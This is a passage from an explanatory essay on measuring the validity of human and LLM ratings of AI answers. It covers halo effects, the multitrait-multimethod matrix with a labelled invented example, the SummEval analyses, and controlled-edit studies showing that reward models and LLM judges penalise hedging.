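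To measure halo, Sunkavalli fitted a Rasch model and correlated each judge's residuals (actual minus expected scores) across the five competencies. The residuals correlate if, for example, a judge who scores an essay higher than expected on grammar also tends to score it higher than expected on argument and organisation. This correlation, called *residual halo*, averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The judges' unadjusted scores correlated much more strongly, at 0.48 to 0.79, partly because people who write well in one respect tend to write well in others. Subtracting the expected scores removes much of that true correlation, which partly answers the objection of Murphy, Jako and Anhalt. It also hides any impression that all the judges share, because the model's estimate of an essay's quality includes that impression.

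Whether 0.264 is high depends on the comparison. Sunkavalli first compared it with trained human raters of American school essays, whose residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set of essays and 0.26 on another. By the rule set before the data came in, the LLM judges showed more halo than people, but only just. But the judges and the people had scored different essays on different scales. So Sunkavalli had 11 of the judges score the American essays on the same scales as the human raters, and put everyone into one Rasch model per set:

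| | LLM judges | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| First essay set | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second essay set | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Adding LLM judges to the statistical model raised the human raters' residual halo from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59, although the human ratings had not changed. No LLM judge then exceeded the human rater with more halo, so there is no credible evidence that LLM judges are worse than trained people in this respect.

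A likely reason is that each essay's estimated quality, θ, depends partly on the same ratings that are being tested for halo. When only two people rate an essay, half of each rater's private impression goes into θ and so disappears from the residuals, but with 13 raters hardly any of it does. Eleven of the 13 were LLM judges, so any impression they shared also went into θ, and a human rater who saw the essay differently appeared to have a halo. If this explanation is right, the second comparison favours the judges. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and warns against comparing residual halo between studies that fit their models to different raters or scales.

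Comparing each judge with itself avoids most of these difficulties. Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges score 125 of the Portuguese essays again, with a separate call for each competency so that no score could influence the next. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six judges. Some of the fall could come from random variation between calls, which weakens any correlation, but the change is in the same direction as Ito and Kashima's result for people.

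Some halo effect remained when each criterion was scored in a separate call, because every call still included the whole essay, and a judge that overrates fluent writing can do so in all five. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their LLM judges with all the criteria in one call and with one criterion per call, and the judges made the same mistakes as one another in both setups.

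## The multitrait-multimethod test

When two traits are rated with the same method, the correlation between the ratings reflects both halo and the true correlation between the traits. Measuring the same traits with a second method can separate the two. In the earlier example, 50% of each rating's variance came from the trait and 30% from a general impression, so a true correlation of −0.2 between accuracy and completeness appeared as 0.2.

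Now suppose a second method has the same shares of trait and impression, but its impression is unrelated to the first method's. The two accuracy scores have only the trait in common, so they correlate at 0.5. Accuracy by one method and completeness by the other correlate at 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1. Dividing −0.1 by 0.5 recovers the true correlation between the two traits, −0.2. Subtracting −0.1 from the correlation of 0.2 within one method leaves 0.3, the share of variance from the impression.

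If the shares differ from one measure to another, four correlations do the same job. For traits A and B measured by methods 1 and 2,

(true correlation)² = [r(A₁,B₂) × r(B₁,A₂)] ÷ [r(A₁,A₂) × r(B₁,B₂)]

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) bases a test on comparisons of this kind, though it compares the correlations directly, without further calculation.

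### The matrix and its requirements

Campbell and Fiske regard every measure as a combination of a trait and a method, because a score always reflects both. A *multitrait-multimethod matrix* is a table of the correlations among several traits, each measured by several methods. It contains four kinds of entry:

| | Same method | Different methods |
|---|---|---|
| **Same trait** | Reliability | Validity value |
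| **Different traits** | True correlation plus halo and other effects of the method | True correlation, if the methods share no bias |

Reliability and validity differ only by degree here. Reliability is agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity is agreement between two very different ways. Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

1. *Convergence.* Validity values should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.
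2. *Distinct traits.* A validity value should be higher than the correlation of either measure with a different trait measured by the other method.
3. *Trait over method.* A validity value should also be higher than the correlation of either measure with a different trait measured by the same method.
4. *Stable pattern.* The traits should relate to one another in the same way whichever methods measure them.

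Convergence is evidence of convergent validity, and the other three requirements concern discriminant validity.

One of their examples uses data on schoolchildren that Kelley and Krey published in 1934. Pupils judged one another's character, and a word-association test measured the same traits. These are the results for the four most valid of the eight traits:

| | Courtesy | Honesty | Poise | School drive |
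|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two methods | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Highest correlation with another trait in the peer ratings | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Reliability of the peer rating | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Reliability of the association test | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

Peer ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, almost as high as their reliabilities. But peer ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy scores from the association test, so the correlation between the peer ratings is weak evidence that polite children are honest.

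The association test was so unreliable that it could not have agreed strongly with any other measure. Correcting for unreliability, as with the HelpSteer scores, raises the agreement to about 0.27 for courtesy and about 0.28 for school drive, the highest of the four. Noise therefore explains only part of the low agreement. The low values also don't show which method is at fault. When two methods fail to agree, Campbell and Fiske advise researchers to consider that neither method measures the trait, that only one of them does, or that the trait is not a single thing.

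In another of their examples, attitudes to one's father and one's boss correlated at 0.64 in an interview, which seemed to show a general attitude to authority. The interview results agreed moderately with those from a checklist on attitudes to the father (0.40), but not on attitudes to the boss (−0.10).

A third example is closer to the problem of rating AI answers. Mayo compared peer ratings of 166 people's intelligence and effort with objective measures of both. The two peer ratings correlated with each other at 0.66, while the two objective measures correlated at 0.10. Peer-rated intelligence correlated at 0.46 with both measured intelligence and measured effort. Similarly, a crowd's accuracy scores could correlate fairly well with the truth and equally well with how much an answer hedges.

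### A worked example for AI answers

The following matrix is invented. Suppose researchers collect 200 answers to factual questions like the one about the Suez Canal, and measure each property in three ways:

| | Crowd | Expert | Automatic or behavioural |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Factual error (E)** | Panel's rating of how much is false | Check of each claim against sources | Program that compares names and dates with a database |
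| **Expressed uncertainty (U)** | Panel's rating of how doubtful it sounds | Coding of each hedge and its strength | Count of hedging phrases |
| **Helpfulness (H)** | Panel's rating | Judgement against a written account of the user's need | Share of test users who complete a task with the answer |

The researchers reverse the helpfulness scores to keep the signs simple, so a high H means an unhelpful answer. Reliabilities are in brackets and validity values are in bold. The crowd's reliability is its agreement with a second panel of crowdworkers using the same form.

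| | Crowd E | Crowd U | Crowd H | Expert E | Expert U | Expert H | Auto E | Auto U | Auto H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Crowd E** | (0.72) | | | | | | | | |
| **Crowd U** | 0.53 | (0.86) | | | | | | | |
| **Crowd H** | 0.44 | 0.28 | (0.82) | | | | | | |
| **Expert E** | **0.31** | 0.07 | 0.23 | (0.90) | | | | | |
| **Expert U** | 0.43 | **0.72** | 0.12 | 0.09 | (0.92) | | | | |
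| **Expert H** | 0.16 | 0.12 | **0.49** | 0.29 | 0.16 | (0.80) | | | |
| **Auto E** | **0.28** | 0.06 | 0.21 | **0.72** | 0.07 | 0.24 | (0.95) | | |
| **Auto U** | 0.36 | **0.60** | 0.10 | 0.07 | **0.68** | 0.11 | 0.06 | (1.00) | |
| **Auto H** | 0.13 | 0.10 | **0.39** | 0.22 | 0.11 | **0.45** | 0.19 | 0.09 | (0.60) |

Expressed uncertainty easily passes the test of convergence, since its three measures correlate at 0.60 to 0.72. For factual error, the experts' scores correlate with the database at 0.72, but the crowd's scores correlate at only 0.31 with the experts' and 0.28 with the database. With 200 answers, even 0.28 is clearly above zero (its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.40). But crowd and expert scores share less than a tenth of their variance, so the crowd's scores are a poor substitute for checking the facts.

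Expressed uncertainty passes the test for distinct traits. The crowd's and the experts' uncertainty scores correlate at 0.72, while the crowd's uncertainty scores correlate at no more than 0.12 with the experts' other scores, and the experts' uncertainty scores at no more than 0.43 with the crowd's other scores. Factual error fails because the crowd's error scores correlate more strongly with the experts' coding of hedges (0.43) than with their coding of errors (0.31). When crowdworkers report errors in these answers, they are responding more to doubtful wording than to false claims.

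*Trait over method.* The experts' error scores pass against the database. They agree with it at 0.72, far above their correlations of 0.09 and 0.29 with the experts' scores for the other two traits. The crowd's error scores fail again, since they agree with the experts' at 0.31 but correlate with the crowd's own uncertainty and helpfulness scores at 0.53 and 0.44. Helpfulness gives a mixed result. The crowd's helpfulness scores agree with the experts' at 0.49, just above their 0.44 correlation with the crowd's error scores, but with the users' success at only 0.39.

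In the experts' ratings, the strongest correlation is between error and unhelpfulness (0.29), followed by uncertainty and unhelpfulness (0.16), then error and uncertainty (0.09). The order is the same in the automatic measures, so the experts' ratings and the automatic measures pass the stable-pattern test. The crowd's ratings fail because their strongest correlation is between error and uncertainty.

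The matrix also suggests that the crowd's error scores are the problem and that its uncertainty scores are sound. The crowd's error scores correlate at 0.43 with the experts' uncertainty scores, but the experts' error scores correlate at only 0.07 with the crowd's uncertainty scores. If false answers really did contain more hedging, both correlations should be high. Researchers could still use the crowd to rate how doubtful an answer sounds and use another method to find errors.

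The formula for the true correlation between error and uncertainty gives 0.10 when applied to the experts and the automatic measures, but 0.37 when applied to the crowd and the experts. The second figure is higher because hedging itself raises the crowd's error scores. The formula leaves out this effect because it treats each score as reflecting only its own trait and a general impression.

Campbell and Fiske point out that passing the test can distinguish a measure only from the other measures in the matrix. The experts' error scores in this example are distinct from hedging and helpfulness, but they might still overlap with completeness, which nobody measured.

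### The SummEval ratings

In 2023, Xiao and colleagues built a matrix from the human ratings in SummEval, a 2021 dataset of machine-written news summaries. Three experts had scored summaries by 17 systems on a scale of 1 to 5 for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the source article. All the systems predate today's language models, so the results are useful as evidence about ratings but not about current AI.

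Xiao and colleagues treated each expert as a method, averaged each system's scores, and compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Seventeen systems make 136 pairs, so a τ of 0.65 means that two rankings agree on about 112 of them.

| Attribute | Agreement between experts | Each expert's highest correlation with another attribute |
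|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.65 to 0.71 |
| Consistency | 0.68 to 0.79 | 0.44 to 0.67 |
| Fluency | 0.40 to 0.63 | 0.44 to 0.65 |
| Relevance | 0.72 to 0.79 | 0.65 to 0.71 |

Consistency, the attribute closest to factual accuracy, did well on this test. The experts agreed on it, and each expert's consistency scores correlated only weakly or moderately with their coherence scores (0.09 to 0.41). The narrowest margin was for one expert whose consistency and relevance scores correlated at 0.67, compared with 0.68 for that expert's lowest agreement with a colleague on consistency.

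Coherence and relevance were much harder to tell apart. One expert's coherence scores correlated slightly better with a colleague's relevance scores (0.72) than with that colleague's coherence scores (0.69). Xiao and colleagues suspect that the experts were rating one underlying quality under two names. Fluency did even worse on the distinct-traits requirement, failing it for every pair of experts. In one pair, the two experts' fluency scores correlated at 0.53, while one expert's fluency scores correlated at 0.74 with the other's relevance scores.

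A factor analysis of the same ratings supported the same conclusion, with an estimated correlation of 0.86 between coherence and relevance and 0.51 between coherence and consistency. But the model had a factor for each attribute and none for the individual experts. A general impression that influenced several of an expert's scores could therefore raise the estimated correlations, so part of the 0.86 may be due to a halo effect.

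Xiao and colleagues also tested G-Eval, a way of prompting GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to score text on each attribute. Scores from the same model correlated at more than 0.70 in 7 of 12 comparisons between different attributes, and GPT-4's coherence and relevance scores correlated at 0.90. GPT-4's coherence scores correlated more strongly with the experts' scores for fluency and relevance (0.75 each) than with their scores for coherence (0.65). GPT-4's consistency scores narrowly met the first three requirements, correlating at 0.72 with the experts' consistency scores and at 0.71 with GPT-4's own relevance scores.

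### What 17 systems can support

Margins of 0.01 or 0.03 mean little with 17 systems. A common approximation for the 95 per cent interval around Kendall's τ is

tanh(artanh τ ± 1.96 × √(0.437 ÷ (n − 4)))

where n is the number of systems. For the 0.69 agreement on coherence, the interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.84. For the 0.72 between coherence and relevance, it runs from 0.50 to 0.85. The data can't show which is higher. They do support the broader contrast between consistency and coherence. The expert with the clearest separation had a correlation of 0.09 between the two, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.42, while this expert's agreement with a colleague on consistency was 0.79, with an interval from 0.61 to 0.89.

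Systems from the same developer may also resemble one another, so 17 systems may provide less information than 17 independent ones. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, another study with few models, Contreras (2026) estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 with 80 per cent power would take about 50 models.

The analysis also compares systems rather than individual summaries. Averaging over 100 articles removes much of the random error, so experts could rank systems correctly for factual consistency even if they often misjudged single summaries. Testing whether a rating can reveal a false answer requires correlations across individual answers. The 200 answers in the invented matrix would suit that test better than the 17 system averages.

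### When raters count as methods

The main objection to the SummEval matrix is that its three methods are three experts using the same scales. By Campbell and Fiske's distinction, agreement between such similar measurements is closer to reliability than to validity. If all three trust confident wording, they will agree about which summaries are accurate but may all be wrong.

In the invented matrix, the crowd's error scores failed three of the four requirements when the researchers compared them with expert coding. If the researchers had no experts and treated two panels of crowdworkers as two methods, the same flawed scores would meet the first three requirements. The panels' agreement on factual error is 0.72, the figure in brackets. Their error scores correlate at only 0.53 with uncertainty and 0.44 with unhelpfulness within a panel, and at about the same level or lower between panels.

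A bias that two methods share raises the correlations between them. In the example at the start of this section, if the two methods shared the whole general impression, agreement on accuracy would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and the correlation between accuracy and completeness across methods would rise from −0.1 to 0.2. Dividing the second correlation by the first would then give an estimated true correlation of 0.25 instead of −0.2. Campbell and Fiske's comparison of the two correlations partly avoids this problem, because the difference between them is still 0.6, which is evidence that the measures capture something specific to accuracy.

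However, this answer works only for a bias that affects all the traits equally. If confident wording makes every rater miss false claims but doesn't affect their other scores, it raises their agreement only on factual error. In the matrix, this would look exactly like a valid measure of factual error. Hosking and colleagues' assertiveness experiment suggests that crowdworkers share such a bias.

Failing such a lenient test is more informative than passing it. Campbell and Fiske mention a study of halo by Chi in which each rater could count as a method. The ratings generally failed the trait-over-method requirement, because different raters' scores for the same trait agreed less well than one rater's scores for different traits. Campbell and Fiske still saw some validity in the ratings, to the extent that different raters agreed better about the same trait than about different traits.

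LLM judges show the problem clearly because a researcher can rerun the same judge at will. Sunkavalli found that LLM judges' essay scores reached a reliability of 0.80 with only one or two calls. Even when three calls were averaged, the judges were less accurate than a second trained human on three of the four American essay sets.

### Methods that differ in kind

Campbell and Fiske recommend choosing methods that give no reason to suspect a shared bias. If that is impossible, they advise varying the data source, the judges' role and the scoring procedure. A database lookup does not respond to tone, so its agreement with an expert is better evidence than another expert's agreement. An LLM judge that checks facts from memory is a weaker second method, especially if its training rewarded answers that people preferred.

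Even different methods are not independent if one can influence another. In one study, trainee clinical psychologists rated themselves and their teammates, and staff rated the trainees after seeing both sets of ratings. Staff and teammate ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.71, while teammate ratings and self-ratings correlated at 0.46. Campbell and Fiske give several reasons why staff and teammates agreed most, including that both were outside observers. But the 0.71 is hard to interpret because staff had seen the earlier ratings. For the same reason, experts who check AI answers should not see the crowd's scores first.

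The SummEval data would have allowed a harder test, because five crowdworkers also rated the summaries. Cong and colleagues compared estimates of each summary's quality from human raters with estimates from the seven larger LLM judges in their panel. The rank correlation was 0.41 when they pooled experts and crowdworkers and 0.69 with experts alone, so the two groups were evidently not interchangeable. The higher figure doesn't by itself show that the experts were right, because experts and LLM judges could share biases.

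Contreras used more varied methods, comparing human ratings of 25 language models with ratings by three LLM judges and simple counts of text features. One rated trait was verbosity, meaning unrequested additions such as preambles and disclaimers. The LLM judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. Comparing only LLM judges could not have revealed a shared tendency to rate long answers as verbose.

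The contrast between people and the judges is weaker than it looks, because people rated only 300 of the 2,500 responses and their verbosity scores had a reliability of 0.31. Correcting for this reliability raises the scores' correlation with word count from 0.44 to about 0.79, so people may have responded to length nearly as much as the judges did.

An automatic measure can also fail. Contreras counted phrases that signal refusal and found that people gave *lower* ratings for caution to models that used more of them (a correlation of −0.42), so the study did not interpret the count. A count of hedging phrases needs the same scrutiny, because "may" expresses doubt in one sentence and gives permission in another. Repeating the count on the same text always gives the same number, but this perfect reliability doesn't show that the count measures expressed uncertainty.

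Checking only whether methods agree can miss failures on the other requirements. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the first three requirements to personality traits in language models that simulate users. Of 360 tests, 99 per cent showed convergence, but only 79 per cent met the distinct-traits requirement and 71 per cent the trait-over-method requirement. Creative imagination met the distinct-traits requirement in only 33 per cent of its tests and the trait-over-method requirement in only 18 per cent.

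*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared two automatic tools that extract psychological traits from online posts. Their scores for the same trait had an average correlation of 0.06. When the researchers compared the whole profile of traits within each post, the average correlation was 0.71, which they read as convergence. But profiles can also match because some traits score high and others low in nearly every text. If two tools both find many hedges and few factual errors in nearly every answer, their profiles for each answer will look alike, even if the tools never agree on which answers contain the errors.

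### Modelling traits and methods together

Reading a matrix takes judgement. *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Trochim's guide for researchers, compares it to a physician's reading of an X-ray. Trochim says few researchers have used the technique, partly because it gives no single summary number and partly because measuring every trait by every method takes a lot of work. He suggests a simpler version that leaves out the comparison of methods, but ratings of AI answers need that comparison to detect a halo.

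Statisticians have tried to replace the reading with a model. The *correlated-trait, correlated-method model* divides each score into three parts:

score = λ × trait + γ × method factor + error

This resembles the halo formula, except that each method has its own factor for whatever its scores share apart from the traits. The traits can correlate with one another, and so can the methods. If the model works, λ² is the share of variance in the crowd's error scores that comes from factual error, γ² is the share that comes from the crowd's general tendencies, and the correlation between the crowd and expert factors measures how much bias they share.

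Unfortunately, software often fails to find a solution, or finds an impossible one in which an error has negative variance. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, report that this happens even with simulated data designed to fit the model. A simplified case shows one reason. Suppose all measures have the same λ and γ, and the matrix contains only three values: 0.5 for the same trait by different methods, 0.4 for different traits by the same method, and 0.2 when both differ. Two very different explanations fit perfectly:

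| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from the trait (λ²) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Variance from the method (γ²) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Correlation between traits | 0.4 | 0 |
| Correlation between methods | 0 | 0.5 |
| Same trait, different methods | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Different traits, same method | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.4 | 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 |
| Both different | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0 = 0.2 | 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |

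In explanation A, false answers are less helpful and the methods share no bias. In explanation B, the traits are unrelated and shared bias creates the whole pattern. Collecting more answers would not show which is right, because both explanations predict the same correlations. If λ and γ vary a little between measures, there may be a unique best solution, but many others fit almost as well, and the software can fail to settle on one.

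Researchers often restrict the model to make it converge, and each restriction amounts to an assumption about bias:

- *Uncorrelated methods.* This version sets the correlation between methods to zero, which selects explanation A. For crowd and expert ratings it assumes away a shared trust in confident wording.
- *One method fewer.* This version drops one method's factor and treats that method as the standard. With expert coding as the standard, the remaining method factors describe how the crowd and the automatic measures depart from the experts. Any bias of the experts becomes part of the trait.
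- *Correlated errors.* This version has no method factors. It lets the unexplained parts of scores from the same method correlate, and usually assumes that those from different methods do not.

Marsh and colleagues note that even specialists disagree about which version to use.

### Several indicators for each measure

Marsh and colleagues try to fix the statistical weaknesses of Campbell and Fiske's comparisons. They measure each combination of trait and method with several *indicators*, such as separate questions or raters. A factor model then estimates what the indicators of each combination have in common, leaving out their random error, and produces a matrix of error-corrected correlations. Because the model doesn't divide scores into trait and method parts, convergence problems are rare. Marsh and colleagues then test each requirement formally, with a standard error for every difference.

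They tried this on survey and test data from 18,047 pupils in four countries, covering five aspects of motivation and achievement in each of five school subjects, which took the place of methods. The average correlation for the same trait in different subjects was 0.43. This was 0.28 higher than when both trait and subject differed, but only 0.04 higher than for different traits in the same subject. In mathematics this last difference was zero. With so many pupils, statistical tests could distinguish even a difference as small as 0.04 from chance.

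If the indicators are one crowdworker's answers to three questions about accuracy, that person's impression of the AI answer influences all three, so the model will include it in what they have in common. Using ratings from three different crowdworkers as the indicators mostly avoids this but, like averaging, leaves any bias they all share.

In the invented matrix, correcting for unreliability raises the correlation between the crowd's and the experts' factual error scores from 0.31 to 0.39. It also raises the correlation between the crowd's error scores and the experts' uncertainty scores from 0.43 to 0.53. The second correlation is still higher, so noise does not explain the failure.

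Researchers can also use formal tests to work out how many answers a study needs. Marsh and colleagues recommend at least three indicators for each factor and more than 200 cases, but stress that the right number depends on the model. With three indicators for each of the nine measures in the invented matrix, 200 answers would require 5,400 scores. I applied a standard test for correlations that share a measure to the uncorrected values. With 200 answers, the crowd's error scores would correlate significantly more with its uncertainty scores (0.53) than with the experts' error scores (0.31), at p ≈ 0.01. The more telling difference, between 0.43 and 0.31, would not be significant (p ≈ 0.16). A study would need about 800 answers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

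The requirement of a stable pattern can also be measured with the *profile similarity index*, which is the correlation between one method's list of trait correlations and another's. In the invented matrix, it is 0.99 for the experts and the automatic measures and −0.19 for the experts and the crowd. These values are rough because three traits give only three correlations to compare. Marsh and colleagues recommend including more than the minimum of two traits and two methods.

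Their approach also allows for effects specific to one combination of trait and method. The usual factor models add a trait effect to a method effect, so they cannot represent a method that works well for one trait and badly for another. In the school data, effects specific to a combination of trait and subject accounted for the largest share of the variance, at 33 per cent. The crowd in the invented matrix likewise judges hedging well and factual error badly, so a single estimate of "crowd bias" would be too high for hedging and too low for factual error.

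Marsh and colleagues also argue that a method effect can be worth studying for its own sake, a point Campbell and Fiske had made about habits of answering questionnaires. The crowd's tendency to find fewer errors in confident answers makes its ratings a worse measure of factual error, but a researcher who wants to know which false answers the public will believe would want to measure that tendency.

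## Testing raters with controlled edits

The multitrait-multimethod test uses answers as models write them, with errors and hedges in whatever combinations occur. Researchers can also create the combinations themselves by editing one property of an answer, leaving the rest alone, and seeing how the ratings change.

### What an edit identifies

In ordinary answers, errors and hedges tend to occur together. The models tested in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones. As a result, 64.0 per cent of hedged answers were wrong, against 40.2 per cent of unhedged ones. Suppose raters deduct one point from every wrong answer and ignore everything else, including hedging. Hedged answers would then lose 0.64 points on average and unhedged answers 0.40, so the ratings would appear to show a penalty of 0.24 points for hedging.

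A regression that included correctness would remove this false penalty, but there may be others. For example, models might hedge more on obscure questions and also answer them more vaguely. Regression can adjust only for differences that somebody has measured. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used edited responses because a simple correlation can mix up the effects of several features.

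"It opened in 1869" and "I think it opened in 1869, but I'm not certain" answer the same question with the same date. In the scoring equation with an interaction term, h and e are equal for both, so subtracting the plain answer's score from the hedged one's leaves only −b·u + c·e·u. This difference is the effect of the hedge, regardless of the question or the quality of the rest of the answer. Researchers should assign versions to raters at random, so that strict raters are as likely to see one as the other. Showing each rater only one version also helps, because someone who sees both can easily guess what the study is about.

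### Crossing truth with hedging

To measure both properties, researchers need all four answers to the question about the Suez Canal. Suppose raters give them these mean scores (the numbers are invented):

| | Plain | Hedged | Effect of hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right (1869)** | 4.2 | 3.4 | −0.8 |
| **Wrong (1859)** | 3.0 | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| **Effect of being right** | +1.2 | +0.8 | |

Averaging the two effects in the bottom row gives the value of correctness, and averaging the two in the last column gives the effect of hedging. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of hedging:

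correctness = (1.2 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = +1.0

hedging = (−0.8 − 0.4) ÷ 2 = −0.6

interaction = −0.4 − (−0.8) = +0.4

Raters score right answers one point higher than wrong ones. Hedging lowers the score by 0.6 points on average, and this penalty is 0.4 points smaller for wrong answers than for right ones.

These raters put the plain wrong answer (3.0) above the hedged wrong answer (2.6). A rater who values honest doubt should do the opposite, because the hedge warns the user to check the false date. The smaller penalty for hedging on wrong answers than on correct ones might suggest that raters give some credit for honest doubt, but it could also be because wrong answers are already near the bottom of the scale and have less room to fall.

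The average effects don't show whether raters follow the Model Spec's order. Raters who gave the four answers 4.5 (right plain), 3.1 (right hedged), 2.9 (wrong hedged) and 2.7 (wrong plain) would follow it, but their average effects would be the same as before, +1.0 for correctness and −0.6 for hedging. Researchers therefore need to report all four means, or at least the effect of hedging on wrong answers.

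These experiments also need enough ratings. Suppose 100 people rate each version and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. The 95 per cent interval is about ±0.2 for the average effects of correctness and hedging, but about ±0.4 for their interaction, because the interaction is a difference between two differences. An interaction of 0.4 would be barely distinguishable from zero. Comparing the hedged wrong answer with the confident wrong answer is more precise, at ±0.28, and it is the comparison that shows whether raters reward honest doubt.

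Even this comparison can't separate any dislike of the hedge from the tendency, seen in the assertiveness experiment, to report more errors in hedged answers. Having other raters mark errors in the same four answers will show how much the hedge changes which errors people notice.

### Do automatic raters reward honest doubt?

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on right and wrong answers, each stated plainly or with a hedge. The multiple-choice questions came from four sets covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Plain answers began "The answer is", and hedged ones began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The study's ideal order is the Model Spec's order without refusals. From best to worst, it is: right and plain, right but hedged, wrong but hedged, wrong and plain.

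These are averages over the four question sets:

| Reward model | Preferred hedged wrong to plain wrong | Preferred hedged right to plain wrong | Accuracy lost when the right answer was hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points |

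A model that always followed the ideal order would score 100 per cent in the first two columns. Instead, the five models preferred the plain wrong answer to the hedged wrong one in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which chose the hedged wrong answer 63 per cent of the time on one set. When the right answer was hedged, the models chose it over a wrong one less often, by 22.6 percentage points on average.

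A reward model can follow the ideal order only if it can identify the right answer. When it can't, scoring the hedged version higher is reasonable. Fein and colleagues therefore compared questions that each model got right with those it got wrong. On a test of 57 academic subjects, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain right answer above the hedged right answer on 99.7 per cent of the questions it got right and 98.6 per cent of those it got wrong, so its preference hardly depended on whether it could identify the right answer. DeBERTa showed a larger difference, with 64 per cent and 49 per cent.

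The hedge also made the answers longer, and four of the five models tended to give long answers lower scores. When a language model rewrote correct maths solutions to nearly three times their length, those four chose the correct solutions over wrong ones 7.5 to 25 percentage points less often. But DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, strongly favoured longer solutions and still penalised hedges, so length cannot explain the whole result.

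The penalty was also largely separable from the models' other judgements. Fein and colleagues found the direction in each model's activations that distinguishes hedged from plain wording, then removed it. After that, hedging the right answer changed accuracy by less than 4 points in every model, and average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1 per cent. If the penalty had come from the models' knowledge of which answers were true, removing the direction should have reduced accuracy more.

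*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found a similar bias in LLM judges using an earlier test, EMBER, though those judges are now several generations old. In its best-known result, Llama-3-70B compared responses from a stronger and a weaker GPT model. The stronger model won 58.6 per cent of the comparisons when neither expressed doubt, but only 22.8 per cent when the researchers added doubt markers to its responses. Both responses could be right, or both wrong, so this comparison does not show whether the judge treated hedges on true and false claims differently.

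Another part of EMBER does. Judges had to pick the correct response from a pair with one right and one wrong, and the researchers hedged either, both or neither. These are the percentages of correct choices by Llama-3-70B:

| | Wrong response plain | Wrong response hedged |
|---|---|---|
| **Right response plain** | 88.5 | 95.5 |
| **Right response hedged** | 72.0 | 87.2 |

The Bradley-Terry model converts these percentages into score differences. The right response leads by 2.04 points when both are plain and by 0.94 when only the right one is hedged, so hedging lowers a right response's score by 1.10 points. It lowers a wrong response's score by 1.01. If the two penalties add up, the judge should be correct 87.6 per cent of the time when both responses are hedged, close to the 87.2 per cent observed. GPT-4o's penalties were smaller, at 0.61 for right responses and 0.60 for wrong ones. Both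 judges usually identified the right response, but they penalised hedging almost equally in right and wrong responses.

Unlike in the Model Spec's order, a hedge should have made no difference here, because the judges' task was to pick the correct response. A hedge on a false claim should raise a response's preference score but leave its factual accuracy rating unchanged.

### Stability and sensitivity

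An accuracy rating must stay the same when only the wording changes, but it must change when the facts do. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately. *Invariance* is the share of meaning-preserving edits that leave the judge's verdict unchanged. *Sensitivity* is the share of meaning-changing edits that change the verdict.

Seven LLM judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits to the claims were harmless, changing formatting, formality or the order of clauses. Others made the claim too strong, for example by turning "some" into "all" or "may improve" into "improves". The judges were steady under harmless edits (average invariance 0.945), but they missed about two thirds of the edits that overstated the claim (average sensitivity 0.319). The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a sensitivity of 0.561. The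 judges were mostly small or inexpensive models, so stronger current models may do better.

Chen and colleagues argue that no single number can represent both invariance and sensitivity. A judge that gives every claim the same verdict scores 1 for invariance and 0 for sensitivity, while one that changes its verdict after any edit scores the reverse. Both average 0.5, although neither has assessed a claim. Giving invariance more weight makes this worse. At a weight of 70 per cent, the judge that never changes its verdict scores 0.70, not far below the seven real judges' 0.76.

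Some summaries, such as the harmonic mean, avoid this problem. The harmonic mean gives both useless judges a score of 0. But it gives equal scores to a judge with an invariance of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.3 and a judge with those figures reversed. The first misses real changes and the second reacts to irrelevant ones, so they need different remedies.

The same reasoning applies to people. A crowdworker who gives every date full marks for accuracy will give the same rating when researchers add a hedge. Researchers can detect the fault only by making a correct date wrong, for example by changing 1869 to 1859, and seeing that the rating doesn't fall.

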